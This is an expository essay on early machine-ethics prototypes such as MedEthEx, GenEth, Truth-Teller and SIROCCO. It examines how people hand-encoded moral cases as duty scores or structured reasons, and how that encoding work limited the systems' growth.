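# Hand-coded case features and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in ethical reasoning systems

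## What it means to hand-code a moral case

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computers take moral considerations into account, whether they act on their own or advise people. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns the conduct of people who use computers. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe the field as the integration of moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making, and place most of its growth in roughly the last fifteen years. Some of its best-known programs are older. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, a few small groups, mostly in the United States, wrote programs that judged moral problems by weighing duties or comparing cases. Most of these programs could not read text, so a person first had to encode each problem as symbols or numbers, and the programs worked only in the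 small domains where someone had done this.

Researchers needed such a translation because of the kind of agent they wanted to build. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of ethical agent, which Zhong and colleagues retell with his examples. An ethical-impact agent merely has moral effects, like the robot jockeys that replaced young children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its programmers left it no way to behave badly. A cash machine, for example, pays out honestly without representing honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works out from them what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and works out its next move. Full ethical agents, such as humans, have consciousness and free will. Machine ethics has mostly aimed at explicit agents, partly because such a program can justify its answer by citing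 a principle. But a program can only apply a principle to a situation that it also represents, so an explicit agent, unlike a cash machine, needs a description of the situation it is judging.

### Two families of prototype

The duty-based programs take their moral theory from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties and no single master rule. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. For example, a person has a duty to keep a promise to meet a friend, unless keeping it would mean leaving an injured stranger by the road. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, and the programs are meant to supply one.

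Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, led most of this work. Their project site, Machine Ethics, dates the first program, Jeremy, to 2004. Jeremy covers dilemmas in general and, strictly, has no duties in it at all: it applies the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, on which the right action is the one that brings the greatest net pleasure to everyone affected. For each action the program computes

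total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

summed over the people affected, and recommends the action with the highest total. W.D. (2005) replaced this single sum with Ross's duties, again for dilemmas in general. MedEthEx (2006) advises a health-care worker whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. EthEl (2007) works in elder care and determines when to remind a patient to take medication and when to report a refusal. GenEth (2012–14) helps to draw up principles for several domains in which autonomous machines might operate.

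Case-based reasoning means judging a new case by retrieving similar past cases and comparing them with it. Its counterpart in moral philosophy is casuistry, which medical ethicists revived in the 1980s. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes a program that Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh to compare pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) presents SIROCCO, which retrieves principles and past cases that may bear on a new problem in engineering ethics. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, which models how people decide dilemmas used in psychology experiments. It reaches its decisions partly by analogy with cases already resolved.

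The two families overlap, since MedEthEx also started from cases, on which the Andersons ran a learning algorithm. But MedEthEx keeps only the rule that the algorithm extracted, while SIROCCO keeps the cases and uses them for every new problem. A third line of work formalises moral theories directly in logic. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) reviews several such attempts, including proposals to test maxims against Kant's categorical imperative. Here researchers work mainly on the theory, though somebody must still formalise the situations to which it applies.

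### From situation to verdict

Here, a case is a described situation in which someone must choose between actions, with or without a recorded verdict. All the prototypes process a case in the same four stages: a description in words, encoding, inference and a verdict. Encoding turns the description into the symbols or numbers that the program accepts, and whoever does this is the encoder. The inference step then uses the encoded case to produce a verdict.

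One of Truth-Teller's cases shows how much can happen at the second link. Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. The story takes 33 words. The encoded version contains Victor, the client, their attorney-client relation, two possible actions (telling and keeping silent) and six reasons for one action or the other. These reasons include Victor's financial gain, the goodwill he might earn by candour, and the client's right to know about a professional's inexperience, none of which the story mentions. An encoder had to recognise them, attach each to an action, and name the person who would benefit. The program cannot consider anything the encoder leaves out. Each reason in the encoding is a feature, meaning one morally relevant aspect of a case or action that the program can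 represent.

In a duty-based program the features are duties, and the encoding is shorter. The encoder gives each duty an intensity for each available action, a number usually from -2 to +2 that measures how far the action violates or satisfies the duty. MedEthEx uses three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. A case with two possible actions, accepting the patient's refusal or trying again to change the patient's mind, takes six whole numbers to encode. The program subtracts one action's numbers from the other's and checks the differences against its decision principle, a learned rule for choosing the preferable of two actions. Under this rule, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or forgo a great benefit.

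| Program | How the case gets into the program | What the program computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller (1995) | Finished representations, prepared beforehand | Which reasons the two cases share, and where they are stronger | A written comparison |
| SIROCCO (2003) | People write the case in a restricted language | Which stored cases and principles are relevant | A selection of cases and principles |
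| Jeremy (2004) | People estimate pleasure and displeasure for everyone affected | Total net pleasure of each action | The action with the highest total |
| MedEthEx (2006) | The user answers questions; the program converts the answers into intensities | Whether the differences satisfy the decision principle | The preferable action, with a justification |
| EthEl (2007) | An overseer, probably a doctor, enters the possible harm and benefit; the program adjusts the intensities as hours pass | The same principle as MedEthEx | A reminder, or a notice to the overseer |
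| MoralDM (2008) | A language-processing program derives it from the text | Rules, and analogies with resolved cases | A choice between actions |

Inference is the only step that every program automates. Some programs also give a verdict, but Truth-Teller and SIROCCO do not. McLaren regarded problem solving in ethics as too ill-defined for a program to settle, and meant SIROCCO to give a person the material for an answer. So in the case-based programs, people coded the cases by hand and also made the final judgment.

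MedEthEx automatically converts its user's answers to questions into numbers, but the user still has to make the judgements behind those answers. For a refusal to count as fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation well enough and be sufficiently free of outside pressure, pain, the effects of medication and irrational fear. A doctor who can answer questions about these conditions has already done much of the moral reasoning. The Andersons deliberately treated gathering the information as a separate challenge and concentrated on the decision that follows.

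MoralDM is the exception among the six. Dehghani and colleagues used a natural language system chiefly to reduce what they call tailorability, rather than to save time. A researcher who writes a program and also encodes its test cases can shape the encoding, perhaps without noticing, until the program gives the hoped-for answer. Hand-coding therefore weakens the evidence as well as taking time, because a program's success on cases its own developers encoded may be partly due to the encoding.

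### The bottleneck and its relatives

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the limit set on a program by the work of putting expert knowledge into a form it can use. The phrase comes from the builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement using stored rules. In moral reasoning, this work has two parts. Someone must first decide which features the program can represent. This is a large task, but most of it is done at the start and again with each new domain. Someone must also encode every case, which continues for as long as cases are added.

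Encoding is hard partly because moral terms have open texture, meaning that no definition of "harm" or "public safety" settles in advance every case the term covers. An engineer cannot tell from her duty to protect the public whether a crack that will probably hold for ten years counts as a danger. McLaren describes this as a gap between abstract, open-textured principles and concrete facts. His program SIROCCO addresses it by interpreting a principle through the facts that experts linked to it in decided cases, but a person still has to state the facts of each new case.

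A brittle system fails on cases slightly outside those it was built for, often without warning. MedEthEx, for example, assumes that the patient is a competent adult. Its three duties don't record age, so if a user entered figures for a fifteen-year-old, the system would probably return a normal-looking answer with a justification.

### What would count as scaling

Adding another hundred treatment refusals to MedEthEx, all with the same three duties and two actions, would make the prototype bigger but prove little, because it still couldn't handle a wider range of cases. The kind of scaling worth testing requires three things together.

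The first criterion is more kinds of case, meaning situations that call for features or actions the program did not have before. EthEl is borderline. It extended the use of MedEthEx's principle from the consulting room to the home, but it could do so because the duties were the same and "notify the overseer" replaced "try again". GenEth's use in several domains is more directly relevant to this criterion.

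Next, the input must be something that no expert has to prepare. A form that a nurse can fill in is better than a notation that only the program's author understands, and a program that accepts the case as a patient's daughter would tell it is better still. The useful measurements are who encodes the case, how long each case takes, and whether two encoders produce the same result.

Finally, the verdicts must stay acceptable as the range widens. Who must find them acceptable depends on the program. Zhong and colleagues distinguish normative evaluation, which tests whether a program does what it ought to, from descriptive evaluation, which compares its judgments with people's actual judgments. MedEthEx's verdicts must be acceptable to ethicists, whereas MoralDM is meant to reproduce ordinary people's decisions, including those an ethicist might reject. For Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, which give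 no verdicts, the corresponding test is whether a competent person finds the output sound and useful. This criterion is needed because a program that read any story and then chose its verdict by coin toss would meet the other two.

### The suspects

Four causes might explain why the prototypes stayed small. They are easy to confuse because each results in a program with few cases and a narrow domain, but they lead to different predictions.

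If the labour of encoding cases kept the old systems small, their builders' records should show many hours spent per case and features that took several attempts to get right. In that case, an automatic encoder that needs little labour should let the old designs handle more cases.

A case base, the stock of encoded cases on which a system draws, can be small because encoding is slow or because few decided cases exist. Dyoub and colleagues call scarcity of examples one of the main challenges in machine ethics, and it is one reason they favour inductive logic programming, which learns explicit rules from a handful of examples and is the technique behind MedEthEx. Engineering ethics has comparatively many decided cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954, whose seven licensed members issue opinions on how the engineers' code applies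 to specific circumstances. SIROCCO drew on these opinions. The board has published a little over 650 of them, roughly nine a year, and that number would limit a case base built from them even if encoding took no effort.

The prototypes also depended on ethicists or a professional board agreeing on a verdict, which the researchers then used as the correct answer. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson argue that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide autonomous machines, and they expect such a consensus in many of the areas where people will use them. McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) stresses that philosophers do not universally agree on which ethical theory is best, and that every theory is hard to compute without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. These claims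 are compatible, because people who disagree about theory often agree about a case. The Andersons began with medicine because they saw more agreement there than in business or law. If consensus was the limit, the programs should have run out of usable cases at about the point where ethicists start to disagree, however well the cases were encoded.

The fourth possible cause is brittleness, which would make a program fail even where none of the others applies. A program with plenty of cases, competent encoders and experts who agree would still go wrong on a situation if nobody had thought to include the feature that decides it. More cases of the familiar kind would not help much. Evidence of brittleness would come from testing the program on unfamiliar cases, preferably chosen by someone other than its builders.

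Another possible explanation is that the field was small and had no users. The Andersons presented their programs as proofs of concept, and in 2007 they still thought the main challenge might be convincing other AI researchers that machines needed ethical principles at all. No hospital was waiting for a larger version of MedEthEx. Programs without users tend to stop growing when the grant ends, whether or not there are technical obstacles. If that is what happened here, the small case bases show only that nobody had a reason to enlarge them. Distinguishing this explanation from the other four requires either a record of someone trying and failing to extend one of these systems, or a neighbouring field that used similar methods and had money and customers.

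## How duty-based systems turned cases into numbers

The arithmetic in the duty-based programs is simple enough to do by hand. Most of the moral judgement comes earlier, when somebody decides what each number should be. If the labour of encoding kept these programs small, the evidence should be in who supplied the scores, how much each score had to cover, and what happened to the verdict when a score changed.

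### Jeremy's two estimates

Jeremy's user makes all the judgments about a case, and the program does the arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the input screen. The user types in an action, names a person it affects, and picks one of five descriptions of what that person would feel, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable. The user also picks one of three likelihoods. The program converts the description to 2, 1, 0, -1 or -2 and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two, and adds up the products for everyone affected. A decision with three options and ten people affected takes 60 estimates. The full formula includes duration, but the screen has no entry for it, so a user who thinks it matters has to allow for it when choosing among the five descriptions.

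The coarse scale changes Bentham's theory by capping how much a person's pain can count, which the theory itself does not limit. If an action will very likely put someone in agony, that person's score is -2 × 0.8 = -1.6, and it cannot go lower however severe the agony is. Two bystanders who would very likely find the same action somewhat pleasurable add 0.8 each, which brings the total to zero.

The team concluded that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as people can, if it had the data that people would need. That condition is hard to meet, since the data in the example above are 60 guesses about other people's feelings. But the team gave up the theory because most ethicists think it can justify violating one person's rights for the greater good, for instance by killing one person to save five. The duty-based programs kept the five-point scale.

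### What one MedEthEx score covers

Jeremy takes intensity and likelihood as separate entries and accounts for the number of people affected through the sum. MedEthEx uses one number per duty for each action. Anderson and colleagues write that they considered a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected, and initially combined them into a single level of satisfaction or violation. That level also includes likelihood, because the levels are defined by what an action will "likely" do. A week of nausea and an hour of sharp pain may both be coded as "some harm", and the program cannot distinguish them afterward.

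The three duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It lists four, and the team left out justice. Nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid harm, and beneficence the duty to do good. For the treatment-refusal dilemma, the levels have these meanings:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm to the patient | This action will likely improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
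| +1 | It will likely prevent some harm | It will likely improve it somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| -1 | It will likely cause some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
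| -2 | It will likely cause severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

The autonomy column lacks two values because autonomy is always at stake in the dilemma and forcing treatment is never an option. Accepting a refusal scores +1 or +2 depending on what the health-care worker believes about the patient's state of mind, even though the act is the same.

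The table also shows why the dilemma has so few cases. Only three of a case's six numbers can vary independently. Trying again always scores -1 on autonomy. If trying again would prevent severe harm (+2), then accepting the refusal would allow it (-2), and the benefit scores mirror each other in the same way. A case therefore depends only on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, whether the harm at stake is none, some or severe, and whether the benefit at stake is none, some or great. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases. In two of them, the recommended treatment would neither prevent harm nor do any good, so they are barely dilemmas.

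Two people supply these numbers. During training, an ethicist enters a level for each duty directly, together with the right answer. A health-care worker using the finished program never sees the scale and instead answers questions, which the program turns into scores using finite-state automata, in effect small flow charts. Each duty has its own chart, where every answer leads to another question, a request for more information, or a score. The first question in the autonomy chart might be whether the patient understands what will happen without the treatment.

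The interface spares the user a good deal of work by moving it to the builders. They used ethicists' knowledge of this particular dilemma to decide which questions matter and which answers add up to a +1. Somebody would have to write new questions and charts for a program that handled another dilemma.

### From four cases to a rule

The team trained MedEthEx on four of the 18 cases, but its conference paper on the program from the same year used five. The table below lists the four cases, with scores in the order autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

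| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | -1, +2, +2 | +2, -2, -2 | Accept | +3, -4, -4 |
| 2. A patient believes false rumours about a drug that could only ease some symptoms of a virus | -1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, -1 | Accept | +2, 0, -2 |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | -1, +1, +1 | +1, -1, -1 | Try again | -2, +2, +2 |
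| 4. A depressed patient refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth on his face | -1, 0, +2 | +1, 0, -2 | Try again | -2, 0, +4 |

Swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative examples, in which the first action is the wrong one. The learning program starts from a rule so general that it makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences that an action needs, and adds alternatives where one set of minimums is not enough, until the rule fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Write A, N and B for the first action's advantage over the second in autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. MedEthEx learned that the first action is preferable if at least one of these lines holds:

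1. A ≥ 3
2. A ≥ -1, N ≥ -1 and B ≥ -3
3. A ≥ -2 and N ≥ 1
4. A ≥ -2 and B ≥ 3

Across the 18 cases, these lines are equivalent to MedEthEx's decision principle. Under line 1, the worker accepts every fully autonomous refusal. Lines 3 and 4 give the two grounds for challenging refusals that are not fully autonomous.

Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler method, the weighted sum, as too crude. It would have multiplied each score by the importance of its duty and added up the results, much as Jeremy does with pleasure. Two of the 18 cases prove them right. Let *a* and *n* be the weights of autonomy and nonmaleficence, and suppose no benefit is at stake. If a fully autonomous refusal will lead to severe harm, the right answer is to accept it, which requires 3*a* > 4*n*. If a less autonomous refusal will lead to some harm, the right answer is to try again, which requires 2*n* > 2*a*. The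 first condition makes *n* smaller than *a* and the second makes it larger, so no pair of positive weights satisfies both. In this dilemma a +2 for autonomy works as a veto, while even moderate harm can outweigh a +1, although the two scores differ by only one point.

### One refusal, scored twice

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson work through a milder version of the first training case. A patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, and he understands the consequences of refusing. The drug would probably prevent complications, but they are unlikely to be severe.

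Accepting the refusal scores (+2, -1, -1), since the decision is fully autonomous but will lead to some harm and some lost benefit. Trying again scores (-1, +1, +1). Subtracting the second from the first gives A = 3, N = -2 and B = -2. The first line of the rule requires only A ≥ 3, so accepting is preferable. The program must also check the opposite order, in which trying again comes first and the differences are A = -3, N = 2 and B = 2. All four lines fail because none allows A below -2. The advice is therefore to accept the refusal, and medical ethicists would agree.

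Suppose a second encoder doubts the patient's autonomy, perhaps because his family is pressing him to refuse. The encoder changes only one score, lowering autonomy for acceptance from +2 to +1. Accepting now has differences of A = 2, N = -2 and B = -2. It fails every line because A is too low for the first, N is too low for the second and third, and B is too low for the fourth. Trying again has A = -2, N = 2 and B = 2, which satisfies the third line, so the program now advises the doctor to try again.

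The encoder decided that the man's refusal was free and that the harm and the lost benefit were both moderate. The program's rule was that a free refusal outweighs moderate harm. That is a real moral judgement, and the program applied it to a case it had not seen in training. But the rule covers a whole class of cases and was settled during training, so the encoder had to answer the hard question about this particular man. Changing the autonomy score alone reverses the advice in 14 of the 18 cases, so this example is not unusual.

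The results are just as sensitive to how the encoder separates harm from lost benefit. In the third training case, the cancer patient will die sooner without chemotherapy, and the team scored the lost months of life as both a harm and a lost benefit. In the second, the patient with the virus will go on suffering symptoms that a drug could relieve, and the team scored this only as a lost benefit. If an encoder counted the symptoms under both duties too, the two cases would have exactly the same six numbers. Their right answers differ, so no rule could then fit both. The four training cases are therefore consistent with one another partly because of how the team scored the symptoms.

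### Why four cases were enough

The learner needs few examples because it assumes that if one action is preferable to another given certain differences between them, it stays preferable when any of those differences grows in its favour. Under this assumption, preventing more harm can never turn the right action into the wrong one. Anderson and colleagues treat this as common sense. It is hard to dispute for medical harm, but it is contested as a general claim about morality.

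Under this assumption, one case can settle many others. In the first training case, accepting the patient's refusal is right even though it scores worse than the alternative by the maximum amount on both harm and benefit. Accepting must therefore be right for every fully autonomous refusal, because none of these cases could count more strongly against it. This example settles nine of the 18 cases. The second settles itself and one other case, the third itself and three others, and the fourth only itself, for a total of 16.

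The remaining two are refusals that are less than fully autonomous and would lead to some or severe harm but forgo no benefit. MedEthEx also gets these right, because the learner leaves each minimum as low as the negative examples permit. The team concedes that the region a rule covers this way can be "somewhat speculative", to be corrected if a counterexample turns up. A slightly different third example, with some harm and no lost benefit, would have settled all 18 cases without speculation. Four is also the smallest number of examples that could settle them on the assumption alone, since the 18 verdicts have four borderline cases and none of them implies another. The choice of examples matters as much as their number, because four fully autonomous refusals would have taught the program nothing about when to try again.

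The saving becomes much larger as duties are added. With scores from -2 to +2, the difference on each duty can take nine values, from -4 to +4, so *d* duties give 9<sup>*d*</sup> combinations:

| Duties | Possible combinations of differences |
|---|---|
| 3, as in MedEthEx | 729 |
| 4, with justice restored | 6,561 |
| 7, as in Ross's own list | 4,782,969 |

An ethicist who judged one combination a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need about 27 years to finish the last row. The assumption removes the need to judge every combination. In the three-duty space, the first training case alone settles the 162 of 729 points where A is 3 or 4, and its mirror image settles another 162. Together they make up 44 per cent of the space.

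The number of examples has to rise with the number of duties. Three duties can conflict in three pairs and seven duties in 21, and for each pair someone has to specify how much of one duty outweighs a given amount of the other. Conflicts among three or more duties add to the total.

MedEthEx used four training cases, which took 24 numbers to encode, so encoding them cannot have been the obstacle. Most of the work went into making four cases sufficient, which meant choosing one dilemma with two possible actions, dropping a duty, defining what every score means, and writing the charts a doctor uses to find each score. A second dilemma would need most of that work again.

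### EthEl adds a clock

EthEl avoided some of this work by reusing the MedEthEx rule, but it had to restore the changes in harm over time that MedEthEx had merged into one fixed score. A robot that reminds patients about medication has to track these changes because a missed pill may be harmless at noon but dangerous by evening.

An overseer, most likely a doctor, makes five entries for each medication: when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable), how many hours that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit the medication could bring, and how many hours before that benefit would be lost. The program uses these entries to calculate how fast the scores change. As time passes, it raises the scores for reminding and lowers those for not reminding, until the rule favours a reminder. If the patient ignores the reminder, the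 program raises the scores for notifying the overseer in the same way.

Suppose a missed dose could do considerable harm within eight hours and the scores change at a steady rate. The harm score for reminding then rises from 0 to 2, by a quarter of a point an hour, while the score for not reminding falls at the same rate. The gap between them reaches 1 after two hours. If reminding lowers the autonomy score by no more than two points, the third line of the rule then holds and the robot gives the reminder.

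The encoding now takes less work, because five entries cover every hour until the next dose. But the doctor still makes the moral estimate when deciding whether the possible harm counts as "some" or "considerable". None of the five entries records the patient's reasons for refusing, which could decide the case in MedEthEx.

### GenEth lets the ethicist build the scale

By 2009 the Andersons wanted to drop their assumptions of fixed duties and narrow scales. They proposed assuming only that every dilemma involves at least one duty, and deriving features, duties and levels from cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents the program that does this. An ethicist names a dilemma and two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time, saying which features each case involves, to what degree, and which action is right. The program infers from each feature a duty to maximise or minimise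 it, and extends its scales only when a case requires it.

GenEth relies mainly on finding contradictions between cases. If two cases have identical scores but different right answers, the program prompts the ethicist to change one of the answers, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen a scale so that their scores differ.

*GENETH*, an earlier workshop paper by Anderson and Anderson, uses this method to rebuild the MedEthEx rule for a medication robot that must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses a drug. In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, and the robot should notify. The ethicist enters harm as a feature, and the program infers a duty to minimise it. In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the robot should not notify. The ethicist enters benefit as a feature. Because the right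 action forgoes this benefit, the program infers a duty to *minimise* benefit, which the ethicist has to reject. Benefit then counts in favour of notifying and no feature supports the right action, so the program prompts for one that does. The ethicist enters respect for autonomy and goes back to score the first case for it.

In the third case, the drug would bring considerable benefit, such as the disappearance of debilitating symptoms, and the robot should notify the overseer. But the scores match those of the second case, where it should not. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the benefit scale from ±1 to ±2. GenEth's rule now gives the same answers as the old one for this dilemma, without anyone having specified the three duties beforehand. The fourth case goes further than MedEthEx did. A patient who would gain a small benefit doesn't respond to the reminder at all,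 and the ethicist wants the overseer to know. The scores again match the second case, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction with the patient.

This is a substantial improvement, because the program finds contradictions that a person might miss and the representation grows only where the cases require it. But the ethicist still supplies everything in it, including the resolution of each contradiction, so two ethicists who agree on every case and verdict could still leave GenEth with different rules. An ethicist who regarded debilitating symptoms as harm would have had no contradiction to resolve in the third case. The scale for benefit would have stayed at ±1, and the rule would have had no separate provision for large benefits.

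In the 2014 paper's driving example, an automated system must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The ethicist ends up with five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The system derives its rule from six cases. Because only three of the five scales needed widening to ±2, the space of differences has 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 points, compared with 59,049 if all five had started at ±2.

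The scores depend on conventions an outsider would struggle to guess. In one case, the car is about to hit a pedestrian and the driver has not begun to brake. Both actions still score 0 for preventing a collision, apparently because the Andersons reserve that feature for damage to vehicles. In another case, the road ahead is clear, and both actions score +1 on the same feature.

Although a panel of ethicists mostly agreed with GenEth's verdicts, its driving rule can rank each of two actions above the other. This happens when a driver, alone in a car, drifts slowly towards a bale of hay without braking. Nobody is in danger, and taking control would prevent the collision. Taking control scores +1 for preventing collisions and -1 for autonomy, leaving the driver in charge scores the reverse, and everything else is 0. One part of the rule favours any action that does better at preventing collisions,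 so it favours taking control. Another part favours any action that is at most one point worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm to people, with no condition about collisions, so it favours leaving the driver in charge.

The hole exists because the collision scores differ in only one of the six cases, and in that case a person is also in danger. The learner could therefore tell the two actions apart by harm alone, without setting a minimum for collisions. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine the rule. One more case would close this hole. GenEth can suggest what kind of case to try next, but the ethicist still has to think of a specific one, such as the hay bale, and score it.

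The 2014 paper places scoring during use outside GenEth. It treats time and probability as "meta-features" that affect the value of a feature but are not features themselves, and it leaves them to some other component of the machine. Whoever builds the robot must therefore find a way to supply the likelihoods that Jeremy's users picked from a menu.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) built a duty-based robot for elder care, in simulation and in hardware. In a 2017 version of the project, the robot can perceive ten things, including a low battery, the time for a medication reminder, a patient's refusal and persistent immobility. From these it scores six possible actions on seven duties, producing a table of 42 numbers, and picks the preferable action. No doctor or ethicist has to score the situation while the robot is running, because its designers had already reduced a patient's day to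 ten perceptions. The robot registers the same refusal whether a patient rejects her pill because it makes her dizzy or because she thinks the nurse is poisoning her.

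## How case-based systems turned narratives into structured descriptions

The case-based programs were designed to keep information that the duty scores left out. Their encodings recorded people's relationships and reasons for acting, and SIROCCO's also recorded the order of events. A medical program of this kind could have encoded the patient whose pill makes her dizzy differently from the patient who thinks the nurse is poisoning her. But an encoder had to write much more for each case, which gave two encoders more chances to describe it differently.

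### Terry and the over-age player

McLaren and Ashley took their idea of moral comparison from medical ethicists, among them Carson Strong, who proposed a five-step procedure in 1988. Someone facing a moral problem identifies the relevant principles and professional duties, lists the possible actions, and works out the morally relevant ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case, real or imagined, in which that action would be justifiable. Finally, she decides which paradigm her own case most resembles. Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison needed for the final step, but the encoder does most of the work in the earlier steps.

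In one of the program's stories, Terry coaches a little league team and learns that a player is too old for it. The table shows the story, slightly paraphrased, beside its encoding.

| In the story | In the encoding |
|---|---|
| Terry coaches a little league team | Terry is the person who may tell the truth, and the league has authority over him |
| The star player, Sammie, is three months over age | Sammie and Sammie's teammates are among the people affected |
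| Terry discovers this halfway through the season | Nothing |
| Should Terry ignore it? | Two possible actions: telling the league authority and keeping silent |
| Not mentioned | Players on other teams are also affected |
| Not mentioned | Reasons to tell: setting children an example of honesty, and fairness under the rules of the game |
| Not mentioned | Reasons to keep silent: a competitive advantage for Terry's team, and sparing Sammie distress |

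The encoding records only people, relationships, actions and reasons, so it leaves out any other detail. The encoder could fill in exactly the same entries if Sammie were three years over age and the final were tomorrow, though most coaches would think those facts mattered.

The encoder also decided who would hear the truth, since the story never mentions a league authority. The encoder then had to decide whether Terry had any other option. In another Truth-Teller story, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother. McLaren and Ashley point out that Rick could talk to his father first, and the program can represent such an alternative. They gave Terry no alternative, although he could presumably talk to Sammie's parents before going to the league.

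### A vocabulary of relationships and reasons

Encoders chose from two hierarchies that the developers had written in advance. One contains about 80 relationships, such as family ties and dealings between seller and customer, grouped under broader types such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relations. The other contains reasons. The four at the top are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm, which McLaren and Ashley based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Every more specific reason descends from one of these four. Each reason also has three properties: how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it.

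The hierarchies let the program find similarities between stories that share almost no words. Truth-Teller first aligns two cases by matching their actions, relationships and reasons. For example, Victor, an inexperienced lawyer, should respect his client's right to know about his inexperience, while Terry, in the other case, should uphold the rules of a game. The program pairs these reasons because both fall under fairness. It then labels each reason's strength, selects the similarities and differences worth arguing about, and turns them into English sentences.

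The program compares the strength of reasons without numbers. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and behind on none. Victor's and Terry's reasons are both altruistic, principled and of average criticality. But a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the players on other teams, so Victor's reason has higher trust and duty labels and the program ranks it as stronger. If Victor's reason had been selfish, the program would have ranked neither above the other. It doesn't weigh trust against altruism, so nobody had to decide how much each should count, whereas the Andersons' ethicists in effect made that kind of decision when they scored autonomy against harm.

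The comparison still depends heavily on what the encoder entered. Truth-Teller offers four arguments that Terry has the better case for telling the truth, and two of them rest on a single entry, the goodwill that Victor might earn by being candid. Because this motive is classed as both unprincipled and selfish, the program can argue that only Terry's motives are all principled, and also that only Terry's are all altruistic. If the encoder had listed concern for his client as Victor's only motive, Truth-Teller could not have made either argument.

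The encoders also inferred reasons more freely than stakes. They inferred all six of Victor's reasons from what the story implies, but gave the client's right to know only average criticality because the story doesn't mention critical consequences. A client who needs a complex legal transaction may well stand to lose a great deal. Stakes matter a lot in the program's comparisons. In another case, a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives asks Josh where the third one lives. Because a life is at risk, Truth-Teller treats Josh's dilemma as difficult to compare with Victor's and does not argue which of them has more reason to tell the truth.

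The program's output seems to conflict with the story at one point. It describes the competitive advantage Terry would gain by staying silent as "probably small", though he would keep the team's star player. Neither the story nor the encoding of Terry's case specifies the size of the advantage. Perhaps the developers attached the judgement to that type of reason, in which case it would apply to every team and player.

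The ethicists who assessed Truth-Teller's output found two weaknesses that stem from its representation. Several complained that the program never tested what would follow if the facts were slightly different. McLaren and Ashley accepted that this would take a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people, so encoders would have more to write. Evaluators also tended to question the abstract matches. One did not see why raising one's professional status and making money should count as alike merely because both produce benefit. The developers wondered whether the hierarchy needed an intermediate category, such as selfish benefits from a job. Adding one would be easy, but someone would have to check every stored reason that might belong in it.

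McLaren and Ashley report neither how many cases they stored nor how many hours each one took. For their evaluation they drew twenty pairs at random, and twenty different pairs require at least seven cases. Pairwise comparison makes good use of the labour of encoding, because each new case can be compared with all the old ones, so twenty cases would yield 190 pairs. But all these pairs would concern telling the truth, and a dilemma about breaking a promise or sharing out scarce medicine would need new reasons and probably new actions.

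### Facts in order

SIROCCO's cases came from the engineers' Board of Ethical Review and were not chosen for simplicity. They involve bids, inspections, confidential reports and dismissals, often with several people acting over months. McLaren and Ashley therefore designed a restricted language that let an encoder describe a wide range of these cases as chronologies, or ordered lists of facts.

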